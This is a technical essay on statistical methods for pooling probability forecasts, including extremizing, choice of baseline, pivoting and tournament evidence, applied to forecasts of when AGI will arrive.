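In the model, forecasts contain no noise, so any difference between two people's forecasts counts as a sign that they used different evidence, even if one of them was tired or misread the question. INSEAD (2023) describes a later version in which the pool of evidence also contains irrelevant pieces. Forecasters who pick up different irrelevant pieces disagree even though none of them knows anything relevant that the others don't.

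In this model, everyone interprets a given piece of evidence in the same way, so two people who focus on the same chart of computing power cannot draw opposite conclusions from it. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues note that the model could let each forecaster interpret evidence differently, but they assume a common interpretation because it is hardly possible to learn the details from real people. This is a strong assumption in debates about AGI, where people often accept the same facts and disagree about what they imply.

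The model uses a normal distribution on the assumption that the evidence consists of many small, independent pieces. If most of the relevant evidence came from a single fact, such as whether a particular research method works, the formula could give the wrong extremizing factor even with the right δ and λ.

Finally, everyone starts from a 50% chance. Satopää and colleagues chose this because it seemed the least informative starting point and kept the mathematics simple. The model can use a different prior if the event occurs when the total evidence exceeds some threshold other than zero. Multiplying the average probit by a single factor then gives the wrong answer, because it stretches the distance from 50%, which is no longer the right distance to stretch.

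## Which baseline to push away from when evidence is shared

To push a pool away from a baseline b other than 50%, the extremizing formula has to use the distance from b in log odds:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + d\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

With d = 2, a pooled forecast of 20% falls to 6% if the baseline is 50%, but rises to 26% if the baseline is 15%.

| Baseline | A pooled 20% becomes |
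|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 15% | 26% |
| 10% | 36% |

The baseline can therefore matter more than the factor. With a baseline of 50%, reducing the factor d from 2 to 1.5 raises the forecast from 6% to 11%, but no factor above 1 can raise it above 20%.

50% can't be the right baseline for AGI arriving by every date. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 would be ruling out its arrival in between.

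### Pushing away from a base rate

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) measures extremizing from the base rate, as Satopää and Ungar do. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is therefore more extreme than a 30% forecast.

This follows from their explanation of why averages need extremizing. Every forecaster starts from the same prior information and adds some private evidence. An average of ten forecasts effectively includes the prior information ten times, but the pooled forecast should include it only once. Extremizing removes the nine extra copies, so it has to move the average away from the prior probability, whatever that is.

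In one of their models, the evidence consists of noisy readings of a quantity such as a product's profit, and the event happens if the next reading is positive. With their settings, the prior probability is 19%. If two forecasters have each privately seen two readings that average zero, both say 36%, but the four readings together justify 41%. Extremizing away from 50% would move the pooled forecast down from 36% instead of up toward 41%.

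Anti-extremizing can be right in this model even when all the evidence is private. Suppose one forecaster says 36% and the other, who saw much worse readings, says 5%. Their average is 20.5%, slightly above the prior of 19%, but the combined evidence justifies only 15%. The average is too high because it gives too little weight to the evidence behind the 5% forecast, which is much stronger than that forecast's distance from 19% suggests.

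### One shared observation can reverse the correction

Lichtendahl and colleagues also consider evidence that all the forecasters have seen but the aggregator (the person who pools the forecasts) has not. Their simplest example uses past loans to predict whether the next borrower will default.

Before anyone sees a loan, every default rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the prior probability of default is 50%. After n loans, of which h defaulted, the probability that the next one defaults is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Two experts have each seen two loans. Both of the first expert's loans defaulted, so she says 3/4, or 75%. One of the second expert's loans defaulted, so he says 2/4, or 50%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

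If the experts saw four different loans, then three of the four defaulted, so the right pooled forecast is 4/6, or 66.7%, and the average needs extremizing.

If the two experts instead had one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did. The second expert's other loan therefore did not default. That makes three loans with two defaults, so the right pooled forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average of 62.5% now needs anti-extremizing, because 60% is closer to the 50% baseline.

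The same correction can be measured from the forecast that the shared evidence alone would justify. Someone who had seen only the shared loan would forecast 2/3, or 66.7%. The average is 4.2 percentage points below that, and the right answer is 6.7 points below it. So the correction still pushes the average away from a baseline, multiplying its distance by 1.6, but the baseline is 66.7% instead of 50%.

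Extremizing the average can still be right when experts share evidence. If both experts say 75%, the right pooled forecast is 83% when all the loans are different and 80% when one is shared. Both are more extreme than the 75% average.

The symmetric overlap formula from the Gaussian model never gives a factor below 1, because in that model the forecasts only partly reveal the shared evidence. In the loan example, the two reports reveal it completely, so the aggregator can remove the duplicate and see which way the remaining evidence points.

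### How often anti-extremizing helps

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on three statistical models' forecasts for about 1.06 million US mortgages, of which 8.5% defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The method extremized the average forecast in about 80% of cases in both datasets and anti-extremized it in the rest. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), the share of anti-extremized forecasts ranges from 18% to 73% across several datasets. That share is much higher when individual forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate.

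The improvement in accuracy was small. On the mortgages, the plain average had a log score of 0.2347 (lower is better), a log-odds method with no base-rate term scored 0.2329, and the new method scored 0.2327. The results for the cars were similar. Including the base rate therefore added little, at least for models that researchers could tune on thousands of known outcomes. AGI forecasters have no such outcomes with which to correct a bad choice of baseline.

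The choice of baseline also affects whether forecasts fall on both sides of it. Samotsvety's eight forecasts of AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, so they are all above a 10% baseline and all below a 50% baseline, but fall on both sides of a 30% baseline.

### When the aggregator has read the shared evidence

Much of the evidence that AGI forecasters share is public, so the person pooling their forecasts can read the same essays and charts. Satopää and colleagues' Gaussian model shows how this affects the choice of baseline.

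Let S be the sum of the shared pieces of evidence and Pᵢ the sum of forecaster i's private pieces. Forecaster i then has evidence adding up to xᵢ = S + Pᵢ. If the private parts are completely separate, the group's evidence adds up to S + P₁ + … + P_N. An aggregator who knows S can subtract it from each forecaster's total. The average of what remains is x̄ − S, so the private parts add up to N(x̄ − S), and the total is

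$$S + N(\bar{x} - S)$$

In other words, the aggregator multiplies the average's deviation from the shared signal by N. This recovers everything the group knows. The group's evidence makes up a fraction δ(λ + N(1 − λ)) of the whole pool, so the pooled forecast is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{S + N(\bar{x} - S)}{\sqrt{1 - \delta\,(\lambda + N(1-\lambda))}}\right)$$

For example, take four forecasters with δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, a shared signal of −0.30 and an average signal of −0.25.

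| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Shared evidence alone | 37% |
| Average of the four forecasters (in probits) | 39% |
| Aggregator who does not know the shared signal | 37% |
| Aggregator who knows the shared signal | 45% |

Without the shared signal, the aggregator has only a pooled forecast below 50%, which the overlap formula pushes down slightly. An aggregator who knows that the shared evidence justifies only 37% can tell that the forecasters' private evidence points upwards on balance. Each forecaster's private evidence moved their own forecast only a little, but the private evidence of all four combined justifies a larger move.

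In the model with these values of N, δ and λ, an aggregator who knows the shared signal should move the average towards or past 50% on about 39% of questions.

Multiplying by N is right only if no private evidence overlaps, and two of the four forecasters might have spoken to the same engineer. If each pair of forecasters shares a fraction μ of the evidence that remains after subtracting S, the overlap formula applies to that remainder and the multiplier falls to N/((N − 1)μ + 1). With μ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.6 instead of 4, and the pooled forecast is 40% instead of 45%. Even 10% overlap would limit the multiplier to 10, however many forecasters there are.

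The aggregator also needs to know precisely what the shared evidence justifies. The next table keeps the four individual forecasts the same and changes only that judgement.

| What the shared evidence alone justifies | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 35% | 52% |
| 37% | 45% |
| 39% | 38% |

Changing the aggregator's reading of the shared evidence by two percentage points changes the pooled forecast by seven, and nobody can read an essay about AGI precisely enough to rule out a two-point error. The forecasters may also have found the same essays slightly more convincing than the aggregator did, in which case the formula would treat one difference of interpretation as four separate pieces of private evidence.

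### Asking forecasters what the others will say

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes a way to separate shared from private evidence without the aggregator having to judge the shared evidence. Each person gives their own estimate and a guess of the average estimate that everyone else will give. The method, called pivoting, uses the difference between the two.

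Suppose that people are estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Everyone sees one shared sample of flips, in which a fraction s were heads, and each person also sees a private sample, in which a fraction t were heads. A person who gives the private sample a weight of w estimates

$$f = (1-w)s + wt$$

To guess the average of the others' estimates, this person needs to guess what was in their private samples. The best guess is the person's own estimate of the coin, f. The guess of the others' average is therefore

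$$g = (1-w)s + wf$$

In a large crowd, the private samples average out to the coin's true rate, θ. Writing f̄ and ḡ for the averages of the two answers and subtracting one equation from the other gives f̄ − ḡ = w(θ − f̄), so

$$\theta = \bar{f} + \frac{1}{w}(\bar{f} - \bar{g})$$

For example, suppose the coin lands heads 40% of the time, the shared sample had 60% heads, and people weight the two samples equally. The average estimate is 50% and the average guess about others' estimates is 55%, so the gap is −5 percentage points. Since w is 1/2, the formula doubles the gap and adds it to the average estimate, which gives the correct 40%. Extremizing away from 50% would change nothing, whatever the factor, because the average estimate is already 50%.

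Recruiting more people would not improve the plain average either. As Peker (2022) notes in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, every additional estimate includes the same shared sample, so the average would stay at 50% in a crowd of any size.

The aggregator usually doesn't know w, so Palley and Soll suggest a cautious version, the minimal pivot, which adds the gap once. In the example, this gives 45%. The correction is in the right direction but is large enough only if people share no evidence.

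### Experiments with pivoting

Palley and Soll tested pivoting on 72 biased coins, with more than 100 people estimating each coin. In one version of the task, everyone had a private sample of flips. In another, only some people did. In a third, the people with extra flips had all seen the same ones, so their private samples did not average out to the truth.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, reanalysed these data along with nine other sets of judgements. Rilling's variant, the neutral pivot, adds the gap twice. The table gives root mean squared errors for six of the twelve sets, in units that vary by task. The last column shows the multiplier that would have worked best, which Rilling calculated from the correct answers.

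| Task | Plain average | Gap added once | Gap added twice | Best multiplier in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Coins, some people have one | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Coins, extra flips identical | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 1.6 |
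| Hardest general-knowledge statements | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 5.7 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve sets, but the improvement was tiny for basketball, the only task that involved forecasting future events.

Rilling stops at 2 because that is the largest multiplier that can't make a large crowd's expected error worse than the plain average's. Let k be the share of people with private evidence times the weight they give it, so k lies between 0 and 1. Adding ψ times the gap to the average leaves a fraction 1 − ψk of the average's error. If ψ is 2, the fraction stays between −1 and 1, so the error never grows. If ψ is 5 and k is 0.8, the fraction is −3, and the pivot overshoots the truth by three times the original error.

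The best multiplier was above 2 in nine of the twelve sets and above 5 in six. This could mean that people shared most of their evidence. People might also have assumed that others thought much as they did, which would make the gap too small and call for a larger multiplier. The best multiplier ranged from 1.5 to 7.8, and nobody could have known it before seeing the answers.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, directly compared pivoting with the Gaussian overlap formula. They asked 459 people about 500 true-or-false science statements and scored each method from 0 to 100. The overlap formula beat the plain average by 1.6 points, and the minimal pivot beat it by 2.4. Extremizing the average from 50% by a factor of 2.5 added only 0.4 points. The best method beat the plain average by 6.6 points. It gave more weight to people whose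 own answers were far from what they expected others to say, then extremized the result. The researchers found no significant difference between the methods on college basketball games, and suggest this is because that crowd contained no experts.

Pivoting also works less well for very high and very low probabilities. In the coin experiment, both the estimates and the guesses about others drifted towards 50%, perhaps because some participants expected coins to be fair. Palley and Soll found that, as a result, the minimal pivot helped most with nearly fair coins and least with coins that almost always landed on the same side.

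### Estimating the baseline from the same answers

Peker and Wilkening use the same two questions to estimate a baseline and then extremize away from it. Their method assumes that forecasters share a prior probability, which may reflect public evidence, and that each then receives private evidence.

Suppose the shared prior is 70% and private evidence moves the average forecast 40% of the way towards the truth. The average will be 82% if the statement is true and 42% if it is false. Someone who is 90% sure it is true expects the others to average 78%, and someone who is 50% sure expects 62%. Only someone at 70% expects the others' average to match their own forecast. We can therefore estimate the prior by fitting a straight line through each person's own forecast and the average they expect from the others, then finding where the two are equal.

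With that baseline, an average of 60% is evidence against the statement. Extremizing with d = 3, which is equivalent to one of the settings that worked well for Peker and Wilkening, would turn the 60% into 38%. The same factor with a baseline of 50% would turn it into 77%.

They tried this on 910 questions about science, state capitals, art prices and American football. The average was on the correct side of 50% in 69% of cases and on the correct side of the estimated prior in 77%. All of the improvement came from false statements, where the share on the correct side rose from 44% to 92%. For true statements, it fell from 95% to 62%. People tended to lean towards "true", and comparing the average with the estimated prior instead of 50% corrected for this, but often too much.

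### What pivoting would require for AGI forecasts

A survey could ask each forecaster for the probability of AGI by 2030 and for a prediction of the rest of the panel's average answer. If the panel's average was 30% and its members had predicted 27% on average, the minimal pivot would give 33% and the neutral pivot 36%. If they had predicted 33%, the pivots would give 27% and 24%. Extremizing away from 50% would lower the forecast in both cases.

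Forecasters would have to answer both questions before learning what the others think. Metaculus shows its users the pooled forecast, so their guesses about the average would mostly repeat the number on the screen. The gap would then be close to zero even if they had a lot of private evidence. A small group that meets every week has a similar problem.

They would also need the same definition of AGI and some idea of what the others have seen, which the extra question that Frongillo and colleagues propose also requires. Rilling acknowledges that real participants don't know how many others have private evidence or how informative it is, and can't cleanly separate their own private evidence from what is shared.

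Organisers can more easily pay forecasters for accuracy in guessing the panel's average than in answering the date question, because they can check the guess immediately, while the date question might take decades to resolve. *Improving judgments of existential risk* discusses a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. But if forecasters believe they will do better by matching their colleagues, they have a reason to leave private evidence out of their own forecasts, and pivoting depends on that evidence.

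Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, suggests paying everyone for the accuracy of the group's average instead. In Peker's coin experiments, participants with private samples gave those samples more weight under this scheme. The average can't be scored until the outcome is known, so the scheme would suit forecasts about next year's AI systems better than forecasts of AGI in 2045.

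Random error is the main reason to keep the multiplier small. Suppose eight forecasters each independently misjudge the others' average by about 10 percentage points. The error in their average guess would be about 3.5 points. The minimal pivot would add that error to the pooled forecast, the neutral pivot would add 7 points, and a multiplier of 10 would add 35. Rilling found that the neutral pivot did poorly in groups of about five for this reason and improved quickly as groups got larger.

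A larger panel reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If most members think other forecasters are more sceptical about AGI than they are, the gap will be wrong by the same amount in a panel of 8 or 800, and the multiplier will enlarge that error. For the nearest dates, even a small error can produce an impossible probability. With an average forecast of 2% and an average guess of 4%, the neutral pivot gives −2%.

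## What resolved questions show about extremizing

Few organisers ask forecasters to predict one another's answers. Most people who extremize instead try several factors on resolved questions and keep the one that scores best, a cruder method that *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes as typical. A factor chosen this way corrects for everything that makes a pool too cautious, including missing evidence, random error, hedging and out-of-date forecasts. That is convenient for someone who will keep forecasting the same kind of question, but it makes a factor above 1 a poor measure of how much evidence the forecasters shared.

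### The geopolitical tournament

The best-known data come from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and extremized its official forecasts.

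Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, analysed forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Their method multiplies the average log odds by a single factor and beat several widely used ways of pooling. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, gives a range of 1.161 to 3.921 for their best factor.

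That range is wide enough to turn a pooled forecast of 70% into 73% at the low end and 97% at the high end. In the Gaussian overlap model, the factor for a large crowd is roughly one divided by the overlap, so the low end corresponds to forecasters sharing about 86% of their evidence and the high end to about 26%. Having 1,300 forecasters doesn't narrow the range much, because the precision of the estimated factor depends on the number of outcomes, and there were only 69.

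Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit the project's "log-odds-extremizing algorithm" with a 35% improvement over an unweighted average. Training, teamwork and recruiting better forecasters contributed about 10% each. The 35% overstates the effect of extremizing alone, because the best algorithm also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted old forecasts (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Tetlock and colleagues add that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. Extremizing away from 50% can't have contributed to that figure, since it never moves a forecast across 50%.

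Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, come closer to isolating the effect of extremizing. They compared the steps in pooling forecasts, using the first year's data from more than 2,000 forecasters, and found that pushing the average away from 50% helped more than any other step. They used a strength of 3 to 4, where 1 means no change. If this strength works like the extremizing factor d, it turns a pooled 70% into 93% to 97%.

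Some of that large correction probably offset random error. Ungar and colleagues extremized a mean of probabilities, which random error pulls towards 50%, and they report that the plain median was a close second. The median corrects for random error but not for missing evidence, so they could have achieved much of the gain without assuming that any forecaster had private evidence.

The two tournament papers differ on whether individual forecasts were too cautious. Ungar and colleagues say they were too close to 50% and that the transformation corrects for this. Mellers and colleagues plotted individual forecasts from the first two years and found slight overconfidence at every level. If Mellers and colleagues are right, hedging by individuals can't explain why the average needed extremizing. The remaining explanations are missing evidence and random error, the two causes that make an average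 more cautious than the forecasts in it.

### The overlap model on 123 events

All of these factors were chosen with knowledge of the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues tested their Gaussian overlap model without using any outcomes to fit it. They used the second-year forecasts of 44 superforecasters on 123 events, of which 23 happened. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts. For each event, they estimated the information share and the overlap from the forecasts alone. Forecasts far from 50% suggest that the forecasters are well informed, and forecasts close to one another suggest a high overlap.

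The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better). Miscalibration raises the score, and resolution lowers it. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average log odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average probit | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
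| Overlap model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

A forecaster who gave every event a 19% probability, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.152. The average probit improves on this by 0.024 and the overlap model by 0.029, about a fifth more.

The result is encouraging but fragile. Over 123 events, the drop in average squared error from 0.128 to 0.123 adds up to about 0.6. Moving a forecast from 15% to 10% lowers the squared error by about 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and raises it by about 0.09 if it does. Six more surprises of this kind would have erased the whole gain. Satopää and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not a thorough evaluation.

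The low frequency of events also makes the model's score harder to interpret. The model pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it lowers every pooled forecast between 19% and 50%, while a model that used the 19% base rate as its baseline would raise them. A good score could mean that the model estimated the overlap well, or just that lowering forecasts improves the score when four in five events don't occur.

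### Do teams that share evidence need less extremizing?

The same paper's most relevant observation for AGI forecasts is that the average forecast of a superforecaster team "often requires very little or no extremizing". Satopää and colleagues also report that forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less extremizing.

They give no factor for the teams, and neither do the original tournament papers. Mellers and colleagues describe how the project placed its 60 best forecasters from the first year in five teams of 12, but they leave the pooling algorithms to other papers. Ungar and colleagues give a single range, 3 to 4, without separating teams from people working alone.

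These papers report mixed results. In the first year, the best results came from ordinary teams whose members explained their forecasts to one another, when Ungar and colleagues weighted their forecasts, discounted the old ones and pushed the average away from 50%. So sharing evidence within a team did not make extremizing harmful. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* likewise reports that the tournament's best predictions were extremized forecasts from small teams of superforecasters. That finding is compatible with "very little" extremizing but hard to reconcile with no extremizing.

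The gain on the 123 events is consistent with the remark about teams. Superforecaster teams had at most 12 members and every event had at least 17 forecasts, so if the 44 forecasters came from these teams, every pool combined people from at least two. Members of different teams would have shared less evidence than teammates did, so the teams' own averages might have needed no extremizing even though the combined pool did.

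Shared evidence is only one possible reason why superforecaster teams might need little extremizing. Another is frequent updating. Superforecasters updated far more often than anyone else, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.4 for people working alone. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so a typical lone forecaster's answer was often weeks old and took no account of recent news. Tetlock and colleagues report that underreacting to news caused more error than overreacting. Extremizing partly makes up for slow updating, because the probabilities on most questions move towards 0% or 100% as the deadline approaches. A team that updates constantly therefore needs less extremizing, whether or not its members read the same things.

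In the tournament's first year, the organisers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, or to work in teams. Fitting a separate extremizing factor to each group, after discounting old forecasts in the same way, would show how much sharing reduces the need for extremizing. Without those factors, the remark about superforecaster teams is an informed observation that agrees with the theory but does not test it.

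### A factor for the worst case

The overlap model assumes that evidence follows a normal distribution. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) instead look for the safest extremizing factor when the aggregator knows almost nothing about which forecaster has which evidence. In their set-up, the aggregator picks a pooling rule, and then an adversary picks the arrangement of evidence that makes that rule perform worst.

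The adversary needs some limits. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, so no pooling rule can help, even though the two bits together determine the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming diminishing returns, which means roughly that an expert's evidence is worth less to someone who already has other experts' evidence than to someone who has none.

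The measure here is how much a rule reduces squared error from the baseline forecast (the expected value before anyone sees evidence), as a share of the reduction that someone with all the evidence would achieve. With seven experts, trusting one at random guarantees 14% of the possible improvement, averaging guarantees 25%, and averaging and then extremizing by the right constant guarantees 31%. That constant depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number grows.

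This guarantee requires the aggregator to know the baseline. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that without that knowledge, no rule can do much better than a plain average in the worst case. People dispute the baseline for AGI, so this result is at least as important there as the √3.

They also prove that no constant factor works well both when experts share everything and when they share nothing. The argument is short. Suppose there are k experts who each see a signal with mean zero and variance 1. If they all see the same signal, their average is already the right answer, and multiplying it by d leaves an error of d − 1 times the answer. If their signals are independent and the right answer is the sum, the average is only 1/k of it, and multiplying by d leaves an error of 1 − d/k times the answer. The shares of the possible improvement are therefore

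$$1-(d-1)^2 \ \text{ if everything is shared,} \qquad 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{k}\right)^2 \ \text{ if nothing is}$$

The best compromise is d = 2k/(k + 1), which makes the two shares equal. Each share is then 4k/(k + 1)², the most that any constant can guarantee. The results for 20 experts are as follows.

| Factor | Improvement achieved if all evidence is shared | If no evidence is shared |
|---|---|---|
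| 1 (plain average) | 100% | 10% |
| 1.73 | 46% | 17% |
| 1.90 (best compromise) | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | far worse than the baseline | 100% |

In the second row, using √3 as a default loses more than half of a plain average's improvement if the experts share all their information, but gains seven percentage points if they share none. That can be a reasonable tradeoff for an aggregator who has no idea which case applies, but it is a poor one for someone who knows that the forecasters have read mostly the same material.

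The aggregator in this example could also tell the two cases apart from the forecasts, which are identical in the first and scattered in the second. Neyman similarly wrote in a comment on Sevilla's post that he strongly suspected extremizing makes less sense the less the experts' forecasts vary, because a small spread suggests overlapping information.

Diminishing returns may not hold for AGI either. One forecaster might know how fast computing power will grow, and another might know how much capability each increase adds. Learning only one of these facts might hardly change the expected date, but learning both could change it a lot.

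### The Metaculus test

Sevilla tried the worst-case factor on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, applying it to average log odds although the theorem concerns averages of numerical estimates. The table shows the methods that gave newer forecasts more weight. The log score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score.

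| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of log odds, worst-case factor, 50% baseline | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Mean of log odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55), 50% baseline | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Mean of log odds, worst-case factor, 36% baseline | 0.106 | 0.340 |

An extremizing factor chosen from theory did as well as one fitted to the answers, which is some evidence that extremizing doesn't work only in hindsight. The best result used a baseline of 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Sevilla calls this "in a sense cheating" because nobody knew the share in advance, but found that the share had been fairly stable over time.

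Giving newer forecasts more weight helped more than extremizing did. It lowered the log score of the average log odds from 0.410 to 0.370, twice the improvement that then extremizing by the worst-case factor added. The best factor was about the same with the weighting (1.55) as without it (1.50), so out-of-date forecasts don't seem to be the main reason extremizing helped on Metaculus.

Random error near 0% and 100% doesn't seem to be the main reason either. It distorts a mean of probabilities more than a mean of log odds, so if it were the main reason, the mean of probabilities should need a much larger extremizing factor. Its best factor was 1.60, only slightly above the 1.55 for the mean of log odds. The remaining explanations are missing evidence and a general habit of caution, and we can't separate those two using the scores.

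### Should extremizing be the default?

Sevilla tentatively concluded that people should extremize average log odds by default, using the worst-case factor. After reading a draft, Neyman doubted that the share of possible improvement was the right thing to maximize, and found it unclear what a "baseline" means for log odds. He also argued that the factor should ultimately come from data, with theory as a guide.

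But an extremizing factor drawn from one dataset can fail on another. Simon M, a forum user whose script Sevilla later adapted, tried a factor of 2.5 on 847 Metaculus questions. That factor is well inside the range from the 69 geopolitical questions, but it improved the Brier score only from 0.116 to 0.115 and worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. When Sevilla tried 1.5 instead, extremizing did better than not extremizing.

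Simon M objected that some factor will always improve the past scores of a pool that isn't perfectly calibrated, so finding one proves little about the future. By Metaculus's own measure, the community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident since. A factor fitted to all the questions would therefore mostly correct underconfidence that the community had already fixed. Sevilla replied that a community's confidence should change gradually, so a factor fitted to the last 100 questions should help on the next 100, and put the chance of this at about 70%. When Simon M tested this rule on past data, it barely beat the plain average of log odds over roughly the last 200 questions.

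Simon M's other objection is that people who can see the pooled forecast before answering have already taken in some of what the others know, so their forecasts are less independent and extremizing makes less sense. The overlap model implies the same thing, and the objection applies to Metaculus, which shows its users the pool. But extremizing did help on older Metaculus questions whose forecasters could see one another's answers, so the objection is a reason to expect a smaller factor, though not necessarily a factor of 1.

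This exchange makes Sevilla's earlier, more cautious advice look better than the later default. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, which Sevilla posted nearly three months before the Metaculus test, recommends extremizing only if a community's past pools were underconfident, using a factor that would have worked for that community.

Another commenter, Alex Mennen, proposed a different baseline, the same crowd's earlier forecast on the same question. If the old forecast reflects what everyone already knew, the change since then reflects new evidence, and the pool should move further in the same direction. For AGI, this would amplify every swing in the Metaculus curve. In October 2025, the curve gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by June 2033. The newest curve puts that chance at roughly 61%, and extremizing away from the old figure by a factor of 1.73 would raise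 it to 68%. The proposal works if forecasters have each learned something different in the meantime, but it counts the same news almost twice if they all reacted to the same few model releases.

### Pools of language-model forecasts

Pools of language-model forecasts are a useful comparison, because their members have far more in common than human forecasters do. Runs of one model share training data and weights, and if they search for news they may find the same articles. Even with identical material, runs can give different probabilities, because the language model generates its reasoning partly at random. Those differences would count as private evidence under the overlap model, which would justify extremizing, but as noise under the measurement-error model, which would justify a plain average.

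Yet such a pool may still need a lot of extremizing to correct the hedging towards 50% that *AIA Forecaster* describes. If an answer of 60% should have been 85%, correcting it takes an extremizing factor of 4.3. If every run makes the same mistake, averaging a hundred of them still gives 60%, and the right factor is still 4.3. A large fitted factor for a pool of language models is therefore no evidence that its members have different information.

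Changing the pool size can help distinguish the explanations. If missing evidence is the cause, the best factor should grow as forecasters join, as it does in the overlap model, whereas shared hedging should make it the same for one forecast as for eight. Researchers can run this check easily with language models, which can generate as many forecasts as they need, and anyone with individual human forecasts on resolved questions can run it too.

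Recalibration learned from resolved questions also does not always transfer to other kinds of questions. A model may be underconfident about next month's elections and overconfident about technology in 2040, in which case a factor fitted to the election questions would make its technology forecasts worse.

### What carries over to AGI dates

Applied to Samotsvety's pooled 30% chance of AGI by 2030, with a baseline of 50%, the factors in this section give very different answers.

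| Source of the factor | Factor | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satopää and colleagues, 69 questions, low end | 1.16 | 27% |
| Sevilla, 899 Metaculus questions, fitted | 1.55 | 21% |
| Neyman and Roughgarden, large groups | 1.73 | 19% |
| Ungar and colleagues, first tournament year | 3 to 4 | 7% to 3% |
| Satopää and colleagues, 69 questions, high end | 3.92 | 3% |

The gap between 27% and 3% is wider than the range of forecasts from Samotsvety's eight members, which ran from 20% to 40%. The choice of an extremizing factor from the literature would therefore affect the forecast more than the choice of which member to believe.

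The most obvious difference between these questions and AGI questions is the time horizon. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that tournament questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead, and that political events seem much harder to predict five to twenty years out. He concludes that the research does not directly show how predictable long-range AI events are, though he expects the habits of good forecasters to carry over. A habit such as checking base rates may well do so, but a numerical extremizing factor is much less likely to, because it depends on how cautious a particular crowd was on a particular kind of question.

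The tournament also gives some evidence of which way the factor might change. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Confident forecasts were least reliable when the outcome was furthest away, and all AGI forecasts beyond the next few years are early in this sense. If forecasters are more overconfident at long range, their pool needs a smaller factor than the tournament's, possibly one below 1.

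Ungar and colleagues draw a distinction that supports the same conclusion. Some uncertainty is personal, meaning that someone knows the answer but most people don't, as with a rigged election in an obscure country. Other uncertainty is common to everyone, as with exchange rates, which experts predict no better than an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. Extremizing makes up for personal uncertainty. Forecasts for the nearest dates may involve a good deal of it, because staff at AI companies have unpublished information about the next year or two of progress, but nobody has inside information about whether research in the 2040s will succeed.

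The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. AGI curves extend well outside that range. A factor of 1.55 raises 70% only to 79%, but it cuts 1% to 0.08%, and the tournament questions give almost no evidence for so large a cut.

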